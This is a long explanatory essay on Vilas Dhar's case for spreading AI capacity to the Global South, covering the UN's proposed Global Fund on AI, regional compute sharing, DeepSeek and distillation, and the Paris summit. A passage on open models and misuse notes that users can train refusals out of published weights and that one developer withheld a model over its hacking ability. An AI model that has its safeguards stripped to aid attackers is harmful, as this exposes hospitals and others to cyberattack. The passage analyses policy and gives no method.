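# Vilas Dhar on AI equity, the Global South and wider access to AI capacity

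## Who Vilas Dhar is and why he says AI power is too concentrated

Vilas Dhar is president of the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, a Boston philanthropy with a $1.5 billion endowment that funds uses of artificial intelligence for social purposes. He studied computer science and biomedical engineering at the University of Illinois, then law at New York University. According to the foundation's *About President Vilas S. Dhar*, he served on the UN Secretary-General's High-Level Advisory Body on AI, which proposed a global AI fund in 2024, and he is the US government's nominated expert to the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental forum. The World Economic Forum's *Vilas Dhar* profile also lists him as a member of the Forum's AI council and of a working group on AI futures at the OECD, the economic policy organisation of mostly rich countries. Since at least 2023 he has argued in essays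 and interviews that a few companies and countries decide what AI becomes, and that everyone else needs the means to build and govern it.

*Compute* is the chips, data centres and cloud time used to train and run AI models. *AI capacity* includes compute, along with the data, skills and institutions that let a country or organisation use, build, adapt and oversee AI. An *open-weight model* is one whose trained parameters anyone with suitable hardware can download, run and adapt. *Public-interest AI* is AI built or funded to meet social needs the market does not pay for. This is the purpose of Current AI, a foundation that started in Paris in February 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that its initial funding was $400 million.

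The *Global South* is a loose name for the lower- and middle-income countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania. In *From Divide to Delivery*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, Anjali Kaur objects that the label "obscures more than it reveals". China, which many people count in the group, has its own chips and cloud platforms. India has enormous amounts of data but too few data centres, and many African countries lack the steady electricity data centres need. The objection matters for Dhar's case because a remedy that suits India, such as training national models, may be useless to a country with frequent power cuts.

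### The argument, step by step

Dhar's case is scattered over several years of interviews and articles. Put in order, it has five claims:

1. The contracts, rules and infrastructure that will shape AI for decades are taking form now.
2. Whoever holds the compute, the data and the talent decides what form they take.
3. Those holders build for people who can pay, above all in consumer markets.
4. So needs with no buying power behind them go unmet.
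5. The people who live with the results have no say in them.

Dhar said in Context's *Q&A*, a 2025 interview, that society has about five years to get this right before it sets a different path for decades. He didn't explain why he chose five years rather than two or fifteen. *The Fight Over AI Is Really a Fight Over Who Governs*, his June 2026 essay for TIME, describes how that path could become fixed, as procurement contracts and model-access agreements slowly build up until the defaults are in place and undoing them costs too much. That is plausible for a school system that has rebuilt its admissions around one supplier, or for a data centre that will last decades. It is less convincing for the models themselves, since the leading companies replace theirs within months and customers can often switch.

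Dhar told Politico's *5 Questions for Vilas Dhar* that a few companies build technology "that the rest of us consume", and that communities would need compute, data architecture and talent to build their own. He ranks talent highest. In *Future of AI is a governance question, not a technology race* (2026), he told Mint's Gulam Jeelani that the private sector has absorbed much of the world's AI talent and that India must train scientists committed to public purposes. In the TIME essay, Dhar extends this concern to how AI rules are made. He cites an Axios report that Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the presidential adviser David Sacks spoke with President Trump before an early draft of an executive order on advanced AI was postponed. The order that Trump signed on June 2, 2026 sets up a classified testing process that the developers help to design, and it has no public comment period.

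Dhar's claim that concentrated ownership leaves needs unmet requires the most support. He told The Innovator's *Interview Of The Week* (2025) that spending on consumer products and spending on "AI for humanity" are "not even close", and that companies design products to keep people on a platform and buying things. He gave two examples of neglected needs that few companies will get rich by meeting: coastal villages want more than five minutes' notice of a flood or landslide, and indigenous people in rainforests want to predict where illegal loggers will go next.

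But general-purpose models complicate this. A model that a company trains for paying customers can also draft a health leaflet or analyse a crop photograph, and several of the nonprofits that Dhar's foundation supports build on language models, which commercial money did much to develop. The main gap left by the market may be in adapting these models to local needs. CSIS supports Dhar here, reporting that diagnostic models trained mainly on patients in advanced economies are often less accurate for under-represented populations, and that farming systems built on industrial-farm data frequently fail on smallholdings, where soil and crops differ. So the unmet need is real, though smaller and cheaper to fill than a reader might infer from the claim that a handful of firms control the technology.

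### Two complaints that need different remedies

Dhar usually criticizes unequal benefits and unequal power together. Rich customers get useful AI while poor communities do not, and a few people decide what AI does while the rest have to accept their decisions. He drew this distinction himself in an August 2023 essay for the Rockefeller Foundation, which discussed spreading "ownership" of the technology as well as access to it. By ownership he meant that people, whether in his grandfather's village in India or the rural Illinois town where he grew up, could develop AI and influence how others govern it.

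Suppose a company gives every rural clinic in a country a good medical chatbot for free. If it works, patients benefit and the first complaint is much weaker. The second still applies, because the company chooses which languages the chatbot handles well, what it does with patients' questions, and when the free period ends. Something similar is already happening in India, where, according to CSIS, major AI companies offer hundreds of millions of users free access to premium tools and treat the country as a testing ground. In the TIME essay, Dhar calls this arrangement "rented capacity".

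The United States has more compute than any other country, and its citizens were among the first to use AI products, yet in the TIME essay Dhar counts himself among the Americans who sense that others are deciding their future for them. If he is right, moving data centres to poorer countries would not by itself resolve the second complaint either. A national computing centre in Nairobi or Dhaka would give a ministry more control, but whether a village gained any would depend on the ministry.

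Dhar argues that people need a say in AI because it is used to judge them as individuals. Software already ranks pupils, prices loans and filters job applications, and the people affected may have no way to appeal. This answers the possible objection that most people have no say in the design of aircraft engines or medicines either, and that competition and regulation protect them well enough. It is a good argument for rights against the school or bank that uses the software, but a weaker one for spreading compute. The remedies in the TIME essay are a public hearing before a school district buys a grading algorithm, a right to know when a model has been used to judge you and to contest the result, outside review of frontier models, and procurement rules that take account of who benefits. A legislature could enact all of them in a country with no AI data centres. Local capacity becomes necessary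 when people want a system that no supplier offers, or when a regulator needs someone able to test a supplier's claims.

### Who holds the compute, the data and the money

The evidence that AI power is concentrated is strong, especially for compute. According to *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), the United States controls roughly 75 percent of the world's AI compute, and US companies expected to spend over $300 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, compared with nearly $100 billion in China. The paper concludes that mid-sized economies cannot overcome the resulting barriers through national efforts alone.

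At $300 billion a year, the American companies would spend the equivalent of the McGovern Foundation's entire 2025 grant budget, $75.8 million, in just over two hours. The comparison makes Dhar's argument look slightly stronger than it is, because much of the new capacity will serve organisations that rent it, including nonprofits, but it does show who can afford to train the largest models.

Africa has 18 percent of the world's people but less than 1 percent of its data-centre capacity, according to CSIS. India generates about a fifth of the world's data, but CSIS puts its share of data-centre capacity at about 3 percent. Sen (2025), in *Building India's Data Centres*, puts it at about 1 percent as of April 2025, and a 2026 BasisPoint Insight commentary, *Why Compute Is Becoming the New Constraint on Economic Growth*, gives 1.2 percent. By any of these estimates, India's share of the data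 is at least six times its share of the capacity. Sen attributes the shortfall to high capital costs, economies of scale and network effects that favour incumbents, and a shortage of specialists. These causes tend to reinforce themselves, which supports Dhar's worry about timing. However, data-centre capacity includes ordinary servers as well as AI chips, and the data that a billion phone users generate is not necessarily usable for training models.

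The evidence on datasets is thinner. Digital Watch's *The Foundation of AI Democratizing Compute Data Infrastructure* (2026) records a session of the Delhi AI summit in February 2026 at which Sangbu Kim of the World Bank said that more than 80 percent of the world's datasets are skewed towards high-income countries. He said that less than 2 percent represent sub-Saharan Africa, and almost none do if South Africa is excluded. Kim gave these figures in opening remarks without citing a source or defining a dataset, so they are best treated as order-of-magnitude estimates. On the same panel Yann LeCun, who had recently left his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, expressed a fear very like Dhar's when he said "we're in big trouble" if everyone's AI assistants come from a handful of companies on the American west coast or in China.

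Kim also said that nobody can run a data-centre business in Africa without clear applications, and that he would start by creating demand. If he is right, Africa's low share of compute partly reflects a lack of paying uses as well as a lack of access. Dhar partly agrees. He told The Innovator that the key is often "just enough computing to meet local needs", and he favours smaller, more efficient models. A flood-warning system, for example, does not need a large share of the world's chips. The global shares are therefore good evidence of who can steer the most advanced AI but rather poor evidence of whether a given district has what it needs, so they support Dhar's complaint about power better than his complaint about benefits.

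### Nonprofits and AI literacy

Dhar wants nonprofits to have much of the missing capacity. In his 2023 essay, he reasons that many of today's institutions took shape in a world without AI, and he does not expect their default habits to cope with it. After a 2019 meeting on AI and philanthropy at the Rockefeller Foundation's Bellagio Center, he concluded that front-line organisations, and not only technology-minded funders, must understand how AI will change their fields. He also concluded that money alone cannot solve the problem, so the foundation hired data scientists and AI specialists to work directly with the organisations it supports. By his account, these two conclusions have guided the foundation since. In All Tech Is Human's *Vilas Dhar profile interview*, he named "institutional inertia" as the greatest barrier, ahead of technical difficulty, and said that many leaders lack the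 vocabulary to engage.

The difficulty of adapting AI is a reason for organizations to employ technical staff. A maternal-health charity knows its patients and has their trust, but if none of its staff can check whether a model gives safe answers in Swahili, it has to take the supplier's word and is again just consuming a finished product.

AI literacy is the part of the programme meant for everyone else, and Dhar's definition is unusual in putting power before technical knowledge. In All Tech Is Human's *AI Literacy for Social Impact with Vilas Dhar*, he says people should understand how AI influences political and social decisions, in the hope that they will then influence the products. But a tenant who understands perfectly how a screening algorithm works still cannot change its decision unless a hearing, regulator or court will consider a complaint, so literacy will have little effect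 without the procedural rights in the TIME essay.

### What the foundation pays for

In December 2024 the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation announced $73.5 million in contributions for that year and work with 144 nonprofit, academic and governmental organisations. The full list is in its *Redefining AI Innovation With Social Purpose* (2024). Jacaranda Health received $400,000 to improve the AI behind PROMPTS, its maternal-health system, and to add multilingual language models. The aim is better outcomes for mothers and newborns in Kenya and elsewhere in sub-Saharan Africa. Karya, which pays people in low-income communities for data work, received $250,000 to crowdsource AI data in Ethiopia, which addresses a small part of the dataset gap that Kim described.

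The list covers more than its "AI for Humanity" title suggests, including $250,000 to Oxfam America for emergency relief in Gaza and the West Bank, $350,000 for climate journalism in California, and $45,000 for films about the foundation and its grantees. A year later, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation's *As the World Races to Accelerate AI* (2025) listed 149 grants totalling $75.8 million. Devex's *McGovern Foundation's AI grants prioritize institutions over breakthroughs* (2025) highlighted farm advice from Digital Green, forecasts of medical need at Direct Relief, and a UN office's blueprints for centres to narrow the AI divide. Neither list describes a grant to buy chips or cloud time. The money goes mostly to tools, data, training and policy work, which makes sense when a typical grant is a few hundred thousand dollars.

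The grants' results are much harder to establish. The two announcements give sums and purposes, but not how many mothers received better advice, whether an AI tool outperformed a cheaper alternative, or which projects failed. The closest the 2025 announcement comes to reporting a result is a statement that Fund.AI, the foundation's meeting for other funders, "unlocked tens of millions in new investment", with no breakdown. Grantees may well have evaluated their own projects, but the announcements cite no such studies.

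Dhar is also arguing for his own field. He told Jeelani that he thinks his foundation is the world's largest investor in AI for public purposes, and his account of what AI lacks closely matches what the foundation supplies. The foundation also funds several of the organisations that give him a platform. All Tech Is Human, which has interviewed him at least twice, got $300,000 in 2024. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank that had him on its podcast *Who decides the future of AI?* (2026), got $500,000 in 2024 and $350,000 in 2025 for its AI Equity Lab. The Thomson Reuters Foundation, publisher of Context, got $750,000 in 2025. All three outside endorsements in the 2024 announcement come from grantees. The compute and spending figures come from other sources, but these ties are a reason to want independent evidence that grants of this kind work. His question about who decides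 also applies to the foundation, because the lists do not show how much say the communities had in choosing the projects.

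## The UN proposals of 2024 and what became of them

Dhar had a chance to turn his complaints into policy when he joined the High-level Advisory Body on AI, which UN Secretary-General António Guterres set up in October 2023 to recommend how countries should govern the technology. Its co-chairs were Carme Artigas, a former Spanish secretary of state for AI, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president at Google. It published its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, on 19 September 2024. The members served in a personal capacity and settled for what they called a "majority consensus", so nobody had to endorse every point. A proposal in the report shows what most members could accept, so evidence of Dhar's own view has to come from what he said under his own name.

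The members shared his worry about who decides. They looked at seven international AI initiatives outside the UN and found that seven countries belonged to all of them, while 118, mostly in the Global South, belonged to none. They also noted that developing countries hosted none of the top 100 computing clusters able to train large models. In August 2025 the General Assembly acted on two of their seven recommendations by creating a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The three recommendations that directly concern capacity have moved more slowly.

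### A network, a fund and a data framework

The *capacity development network* would link training and research centres affiliated with the UN. A team researching crop disease, for example, could get computing time and training data from one of these centres to adapt a model, then test it in a sandbox, a controlled setting where mistakes do little harm. Public officials would learn how to govern AI. The body also proposed online courses, and fellowships to place promising people temporarily in universities or technology companies.

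The *Global Fund on AI* would collect money and in-kind gifts, such as computing time, from governments, companies and foundations. An independent board would distribute these, partly through the network, to provide shared computing for developers whose countries have too little and cannot buy more, as well as testing tools, datasets and a library of models. The fund's stated aim was to "put a floor under the AI divide", meaning a minimum that every country could count on. The members acknowledged that this minimum would be low, and called it unrealistic to promise compute that even the richest countries and companies struggle to get.

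The *global AI data framework* would set common definitions for training data, standards for recording where the data came from, and model contracts for sharing it across borders. The body also suggested data trusts, which hold data on behalf of the people it describes, and regulated marketplaces for anonymised data. Developers in places with little usable data would gain access to more of it, and the people who supply data would have a better claim to fair payment, though nobody would get new legal rights. The framework would not require chips, but countries with different privacy laws would have to agree to it.

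### What Dhar said about them

Dhar spoke at the Carnegie Council's *Unlocking Cooperation* event in New York on the day the report came out. He didn't mention the fund by name, and he described the new bodies in the report as starting points for discussion more than fixed requirements. He spent more time arguing for independent science. He said policymakers still rely on a few loud voices with commercial motives for their information about AI.

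Dhar also suggested searching online for data on rare-earth deposits in a poor region, then for data on safe surface water in the same place. He predicted that people would find plenty about the deposits and very little about the water, because data gets collected when somebody will buy it. On his account, the shortage has a cause besides poverty, and rules for sharing data would not fix it because the water data has never been collected. He wanted governments, philanthropies and companies to pay for collecting such data, which goes further than the framework does.

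When an audience member asked what had been lost in the negotiations, Dhar, speaking "outside of my UN hat", said that politics whittles down ambitious ideas. He added that some of his favourite ideas, which he did not name, had perhaps not survived in the expected form, but that he was still proud of the result.

His clearest endorsement came in January 2025, when he listed the network, the fund and the data framework for The Innovator and said that the Global Digital Compact "incorporates these recommendations". World leaders had adopted the compact, a non-binding agreement on digital cooperation, three days after the report appeared. Dhar's description was generous about the fund. According to the United Nations' *Objective 5.9*, the compact only asked Guterres to develop "innovative voluntary financing options" that would take the fund proposal into account. The day before the adoption,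 Sweden's deputy prime minister, Ebba Busch, had told a UN meeting that the compact encouraged the creation of a fund, but the summary of that meeting in Digital Watch's *A Digital Future for All (afternoon sessions)* (2024) lists the details of the fund among the unresolved issues.

### "Just enough computing"

In January 2025 Dhar linked his case for "just enough computing" and smaller models to regional sharing, in which neighbouring countries pool their computing power. If he is right, a group of ministries could afford to close a gap that looks hopeless when measured as a share of the world's chips. He didn't say how much computing is enough, but rough arithmetic shows why the idea is plausible.

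A common rule of thumb for the work of training a model is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and tokens are the words, or pieces of words, in the training text. Suppose a university takes an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters and adapts it on 10 million tokens of farming advice in a local language. That comes to about 4 × 10¹⁷ operations. A modern AI chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would finish in under twenty minutes. Training the same model from nothing on 10 trillion tokens would take a million times as long, about 33 years on one chip or 12 days on a thousand. Frontier models need far more again. (In practice the university would repeat the job many times, and would probably spend much longer gathering the text than running the chip.)

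Guterres's staff made a similar distinction in *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), the United Nations paper that the compact had requested. They sorted countries into five tiers. In the bottom tier, electricity and internet connections are unreliable and hardly anyone has AI skills. In the next tier up, universities or ministries have basic computing equipment and run pilots in health, education and farming with models that others have trained. Only countries in the top tier train their own large general-purpose models.

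Modest compute also runs short when a great many people use a model at once. Every answer takes computing time, so a tutor for a million pupils needs a large, permanent supply of compute, even if adapting the model took only an afternoon. El Salvador got round this by making a deal with a supplier. At a UN session recorded in the United Nations' *Bridging AI divides* (2026), Vice President Félix Ulloa said that an agreement with Elon Musk gives every public-school pupil a free tutor from Musk's company xAI. This leaves the government dependent on xAI's terms. Ulloa also admitted that when the government handed out laptops in mountainous areas with poor connections, some pupils played solitaire on them, a problem that more chips would not have solved.

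Electricity is another limit. At the Carnegie Council event, Chola Milambo, Zambia's ambassador to the UN, said that drought had left his country with 17 hours of power cuts a day, and asked how it could attract a data centre. Regional sharing is a partial answer, since countries can put the shared machines wherever the power is steady.

Dhar's example of regional sharing is the Montevideo Declaration, which aims at cooperation on computing infrastructure. His foundation supported UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, and ministers from 18 Latin American countries in producing it. The economic case for sharing is fairly strong. A cluster that one small country could neither afford nor use fully may be worth buying for 18, because a weather service and a hospital network rarely need it at the same hour. But the partners have to decide who goes first when two countries want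 flood forecasts in the same week, and whose law protects health records that cross a border. Dhar did not say how much compute the countries would share or who would pay for it, so the declaration shows political interest but is weaker evidence that any shared machines are working.

Regional sharing, even if it works, mainly addresses Dhar's complaint about benefits. A region with just enough computing power to adapt models still depends on others to train the originals and choose to release them, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did that same January.

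### Pricing the fund

In July 2025 Guterres estimated that an initial $1 billion to $3 billion could move a group of countries from the bottom tier to the next in two to four years. The UN counts 92 states as especially vulnerable because they are least developed, landlocked or small islands. Split equally, the money would give each state about $11 million to $33 million. Building frontier models was never the aim, and that sum would not fund a serious attempt at one, but it could pay for a small national centre and some training.

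The paper had several ideas for raising the money:

- Technology platforms could volunteer between 0.01 and 0.05 percent of the value of certain transactions. Raising $3 billion this way would require between $6 trillion and $30 trillion of transactions.
- Donor governments could sign long-term pledges and sell bonds against them, so that the fund could spend the money early. Gavi, the vaccine alliance, already benefits from bonds of this kind.
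- Creditors could cancel debts if the debtor country spent an equivalent sum on AI capacity.
- Development banks could lend alongside the fund's grants.

The proposals rely more on voluntary contributions than their precedents do. For the transaction scheme, the paper cites an airline ticket charge that has raised over $2.5 billion for the health agency Unitaid since 2006, but governments impose that charge on passengers. The vaccine bonds are backed by legally binding pledges lasting 10 to 20 years. A technology company that volunteers a share of its transactions can stop after a bad quarter, so the fund would find it hard to plan a national computing centre with that money.

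The United Nations tracks this part of the compact by a single milestone, the submission of the financing paper, which it marks "completed".

### Has anyone pledged money?

At the Delhi summit in February 2026, Guterres chose the top of his range. "Our target is $3 billion," he said, according to UN Geneva's *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund*, and he called this less than one percent of a single technology company's annual revenue. That is true only of the few companies with revenue above $300 billion. The whole fund would cost less than American companies expected to spend on AI infrastructure in four days of 2025.

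The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Delegations came from 163 countries, and the co-chairs recorded calls for more investment in computing power, data and skills, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Guterres told the meeting that public support for AI capacity in developing countries was "a rounding error" compared with private investment, according to UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’*. The South Centre (2026), an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, still called for "the establishment of the proposed Global Fund on AI" in its statement to the Dialogue. It also wanted developing countries to control how others mine their national data, so the problems behind the data framework were also unresolved.

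Ten days later, in Shanghai, Guterres said he would soon present recommendations for the fund, as Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026) reported. This was almost two years after the advisory body proposed the fund. No public pledge to it has come to light, although a government may have made one privately.

The network has done better than the fund, probably because a government can nominate a centre it already pays for. More than 20 countries, including China, have nominated centres for what the UN now calls the Global Network for Exchange and Cooperation on AI Capacity Building. This is progress, but a nomination doesn't settle how much computing time a Chinese or European centre will give a team from Malawi. Without the fund, that depends on what the host can spare.

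### The trouble with voluntary money

Most of the governments and companies best able to pay for the fund already hold AI capacity. They can keep the fund small by giving little, and steer it by choosing what to give. The advisory body had itself complained that compliance in AI governance "often rests on voluntarism", yet its own fund would depend on voluntary contributions.

The nearest UN precedent, the smaller Digital Cooperation Fund, gives some idea of what support the Global Fund can expect. It began in 2023 and pays for work on AI governance, digital public infrastructure (shared systems such as digital identity and payments) and similar projects. By March 2026 it had commitments of $8.6 million, according to the fund's *An Open, Free and Secure Digital Future for All* (2026). The Global Fund's target is about 350 times that. The smaller fund's twelve donors include Germany, Saudi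 Arabia and the Gates Foundation, but not the United States or China, the countries with the most compute, or any of the big AI companies. The comparison is a little unfair, because a fund for meetings and safeguards has less to offer donors than one that builds things.

The UN's financing paper suggests that companies might contribute in kind by providing services at cost or below market rates in return for access to new markets and talent. But a ministry that builds its health system on donated cloud credits may find it expensive to leave the provider once the credits run out. This dependence is close to what Dhar later called "rented capacity". Guterres's design offers some protection by including recipient countries on the steering committee, having independent experts assess projects, and publicly disclosing contributions and decisions, but it doesn't stop donors from withdrawing.

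Guterres replies that the fund is an investment, not charity, because countries that acquire basic AI capacity become customers and better candidates for development loans, so later growth needs fewer grants. He told the Delhi summit that the companies building AI would benefit too. His staff also pointed to the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, which has disbursed more than $65 billion since 2002 and works in over 100 countries. Its record shows that donors sometimes keep paying into a shared fund for decades, at least when they can count the patients treated.

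The appeal to self-interest seems weaker to me than the AIDS precedent. If a market for AI grows in Malawi, every company can sell there, whether or not it paid into the fund, so each has a reason to let the others pay. A company that wants the customers for itself can offer free access under its own brand, as several already do in India. Governments are better placed to solve this because they can tax or sign binding pledges. Dhar told The Innovator that public-purpose AI would require governments "to deeply invest".

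In September 2026 the Gates Foundation pledged $1 billion to improve access to AI, according to AsiaOne's *Gates Foundation warns AI could widen inequality* (2026). That equals the low end of the range Guterres gave for the entire UN fund. But a foundation that runs its own programme can choose the countries and projects itself, while a pooled fund would have to share those choices with the governments that receive the money.

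## Early 2025: cheap open models and the Paris summit

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek, a start-up financed by a Chinese hedge fund, released R1, an open-weight model that rivalled OpenAI's best public system at reasoning problems. Within days DeepSeek's free app was the most downloaded on Apple's American store. In *How China's AI Breakthrough Could Make Technology More Democratic*, an article for U.S. News & World Report, Dhar took this as a sign that AI was moving beyond the control of any one country or company.

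Dhar argued that when advanced AI took billions of dollars to build, only the largest companies could take part. The $500 billion Stargate project, which OpenAI had announced a week earlier, suggested that the price was still rising. Then a small company built a rival to ChatGPT for a fraction of the money and gave it away, and Alibaba followed with a model that it said was better still. Dhar concluded that bigger spending no longer guaranteed better AI and that the barrier to entry was "crumbling". In his view, hospitals could build tools tailored to their own patients, and rural schools could do the same for their pupils.

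The United States had restricted exports of advanced chips to protect its lead. Dhar thought this had backfired by pushing developers elsewhere towards cheaper methods and new chip designs. He wanted America to lead an open ecosystem instead, as he thinks it did with the internet.

Dhar raised several objections himself. Criminals could use capable models for cyberattacks or disinformation, quality and safety might suffer outside well-funded laboratories, and American companies would lose money on their closed systems. Running advanced AI also still takes expensive compute. He replied that shared networks and more efficient models were already helping with compute. He proposed common security standards, safety testing, clear liability rules and much more AI literacy for the other problems, and said that the objections "actually strengthen the case for American leadership". The objections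 are a reason for America to help write the rules, but they aren't evidence that the rules would work.

The published weights matter much more to his case than the app's popularity, which is poor evidence because the app's users depend on a supplier just as ChatGPT's users do.

### What became cheap

DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the model that R1 builds on, put the final training run at 2.788 million chip-hours, or about $5.6 million at $2 an hour. That leaves out the earlier research and experiments. Part of the saving came from a design called a mixture of experts, in which only some of the model works on each token. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion at a time, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, that takes

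6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations,

about an eighteenth of the work for a model that used all its parameters on every token. But whoever runs V3 has to hold all 671 billion in memory, which takes roughly 670 gigabytes at one byte each. A rural hospital can download the model for nothing and still have no machine that can run it. DeepSeek's smaller versions of R1, some of which fit on an ordinary laptop, are less able but closer to what Dhar had in mind.

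Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, read the same events quite differently in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He estimated that the cost of reaching a given level of ability was falling about fourfold a year, and thought DeepSeek was roughly on that trend. Companies put the savings into smarter models, so the leaders keep spending more. (Anthropic sells closed models, and Amodei favours the chip controls.)

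The two accounts are compatible. Dhar was right that matching an existing model has become much cheaper, but building a leading one has not. If the cost of matching a model falls fourfold each year, a $100 million model could be matched two years later for about $6 million, which a group of universities might be able to raise. By then the leading developer may be spending $1 billion on its next model. Spending has kept rising, and Tom's Hardware (2026) puts the combined capital budgets of Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon at $725 billion for 2026, up 77 percent in a year.

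As of December 2026, the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, are some months behind the best closed ones. The claim of "capability parity" in a Fortune commentary (2026) is too generous, but the lag hardly matters for many jobs. The Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* describes how Lindy, a start-up that sells an AI assistant, replaced one of Anthropic's Claude models with DeepSeek's V4 Flash to save money. Lindy has engineers who can test a replacement, but a rural school usually has nobody to do that, so it would benefit later, and probably through a supplier.

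Dhar's claim about chips is harder to check, since nobody knows what DeepSeek would have built without the restrictions. It trained V3 on chips that the American company Nvidia had modified to comply with US export rules, so it had adapted to the controls but still depended on American suppliers. Fortune agrees with Dhar that scarcity pushed developers to work more efficiently. If so, the controls helped to produce the cheap models he welcomes, which weakens the case for lifting them. He also treats chip exports and open models as a single choice between openness and control, but a government could encourage open models while restricting chip exports, or restrict exports to Chinese laboratories but not to Kenyan universities.

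### Distillation

Dhar's article does not consider another explanation for cheap models, which is *distillation*. A developer sends a stronger model many questions, collects the answers and trains a cheaper model to imitate them. Because the cheaper model learns from worked examples, its developer avoids much of the expensive trial and error needed to produce them.

In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Sources on the two sides, each with an interest in the answer, disagree about how much distillation helped. Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) that an unnamed US official called distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap,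 while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

If the official is right, cheap models depend on expensive ones, so some company has to keep paying to develop frontier models. That company can block suspicious accounts or keep its best model to itself, and the open models would then probably fall further behind. A clinic that already has a good model on its server would lose nothing, but a country that plans its health service around next year's free release could lose a lot and would have no say in the company's decision.

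A ban on distillation would hurt Dhar's cause, though. DeepSeek made its small versions of R1 by distilling the full model into open models from Alibaba and Meta, and a university could use the same method to make a farming adviser small enough to run on a cheap computer. An open letter that Microsoft (2026) published in August calls for targeted rules against unlawful extraction from closed models instead of "sweeping restrictions" on the technique, and for America to lead in open-weight AI. Dhar had asked for something similar 19 months earlier, although Microsoft also earns money by renting out computers to people who run such models.

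### Open models and misuse

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release because of its hacking ability. The company gave selected organisations access first so they could secure their software. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of trend, but a less certain gain in finding them.

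A head start of this kind works only while the developer controls access. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that when Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public in June, it added safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic could not have rerouted requests to a model running on an attacker's own computer. A developer also cannot recall published weights, and users can train the refusals out of them.

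The misuse objection is therefore stronger than it was when Dhar answered it. Safety testing before release looks like the most useful of his proposed remedies, because the developer can still decide not to publish the model. Liability rules could hold the company that releases a model responsible, but rarely an anonymous attacker, and a company liable for every misuse might stop releasing models. AI literacy may help people spot a faked video, but it will do little to protect a hospital whose server has an unpatched flaw. The small hospitals and charities Dhar wants to help are often the slowest to patch.

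But the Mythos case also supports his complaint about power. One company decided who could defend themselves first, and everyone else had to wait. Most of what he wants from open models is harmless, since a crop-disease classifier can't be used to hack a bank. He could accept limits on releasing the most dangerous models and keep nearly all of his programme, but the article does not specify what limits he would accept.

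### What Dhar wanted from Paris

The AI Action Summit met in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, after summits at Bletchley Park in England and in Seoul. In January Dhar had told The Innovator that the summit could move the conversation away from "fear-driven debates" about risk and towards solutions. He wanted communities and civil society to take part alongside governments and technologists, and he hoped for clearer governance, a shared digital commons and a coalition to steer AI.

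A speaker biography lists the summit among the events where he regularly speaks, but the public record covers only his foundation's role there, not what he said. The foundation was a core partner in Current AI. It was also a founding partner of ROOST, a project to make online safety tools openly available. ROOST had raised $27 million for its first four years, according to Axios' *Paris AI summit forecast* (2025). That money funds work consistent with his view that openness and safety can go together.

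The Paris summit changed the subject, as Dhar had wanted. The British summit had admitted about 100 people, while Paris drew more than 1,000 from over 100 countries. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* found that safety had almost disappeared from the official documents. President Emmanuel Macron used the event to promote France, announcing more than €109 billion in investment.

Sixty-one countries and regional blocs, including China, signed the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). The statement lists wider access to AI first among its priorities, calls for helping developing countries build AI capacity, and mentions "avoiding market concentration". The measures that follow are a platform for public-interest AI, more work on energy use, and a network of observatories to study jobs, none of which deals with market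 concentration.

The United States and Britain refused to sign. A British spokesperson said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little on national security. CSIS reported that the Americans disliked its emphasis on multilateralism, diversity and the environment. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that America meant to stay ahead and would cooperate on its own terms, a position far from the shared rule-making in Dhar's article. The US government did take up another of his ideas in July 2025, when its AI Action Plan encouraged open-weight models, partly to spread American technology and values.

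### Current AI since the launch

Current AI started with seven core partners: the French government, Google, Salesforce, AI Collaborative, and the Ford, MacArthur and McGovern foundations. Nine countries joined as partners, including Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria. Current AI's *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership* (2025) does not break the initial $400 million down by donor, so it gives no idea of how much influence each might have bought. The partnership planned to work on three things:

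- **Data:** wider access to locally relevant datasets in areas such as health, education and the media.
- **Openness:** common standards and tools that anyone can adapt.
- **Accountability:** auditing, transparency and public involvement.

The MacArthur Foundation gave Current AI's target as $2.5 billion over five years. In July 2026, almost a third of the way through that period, Stanciuc's *Current AI is building a public alternative to Big Tech AI* put the committed sum at $400 million, unchanged since the launch and about a sixth of the target.

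Ayah Bdeir, who had led AI strategy at Mozilla, became chief executive of Current AI in January 2026. In an interview in Graham's *Open Source Is Mischief*, she described its work as "fund, build, bridge". Current AI gives grants, builds its own products and connects people doing similar work elsewhere. One grant programme, Culture Preservation, came out of her attempt to generate an image of an Iftar dinner, the meal that ends a day's fast in Ramadan. The image showed orange hummus, tiny portions and no water. Bdeir blamed training images that show the Arab world mostly as Westerners have pictured it. Current AI's data work is meant to fill gaps like this.

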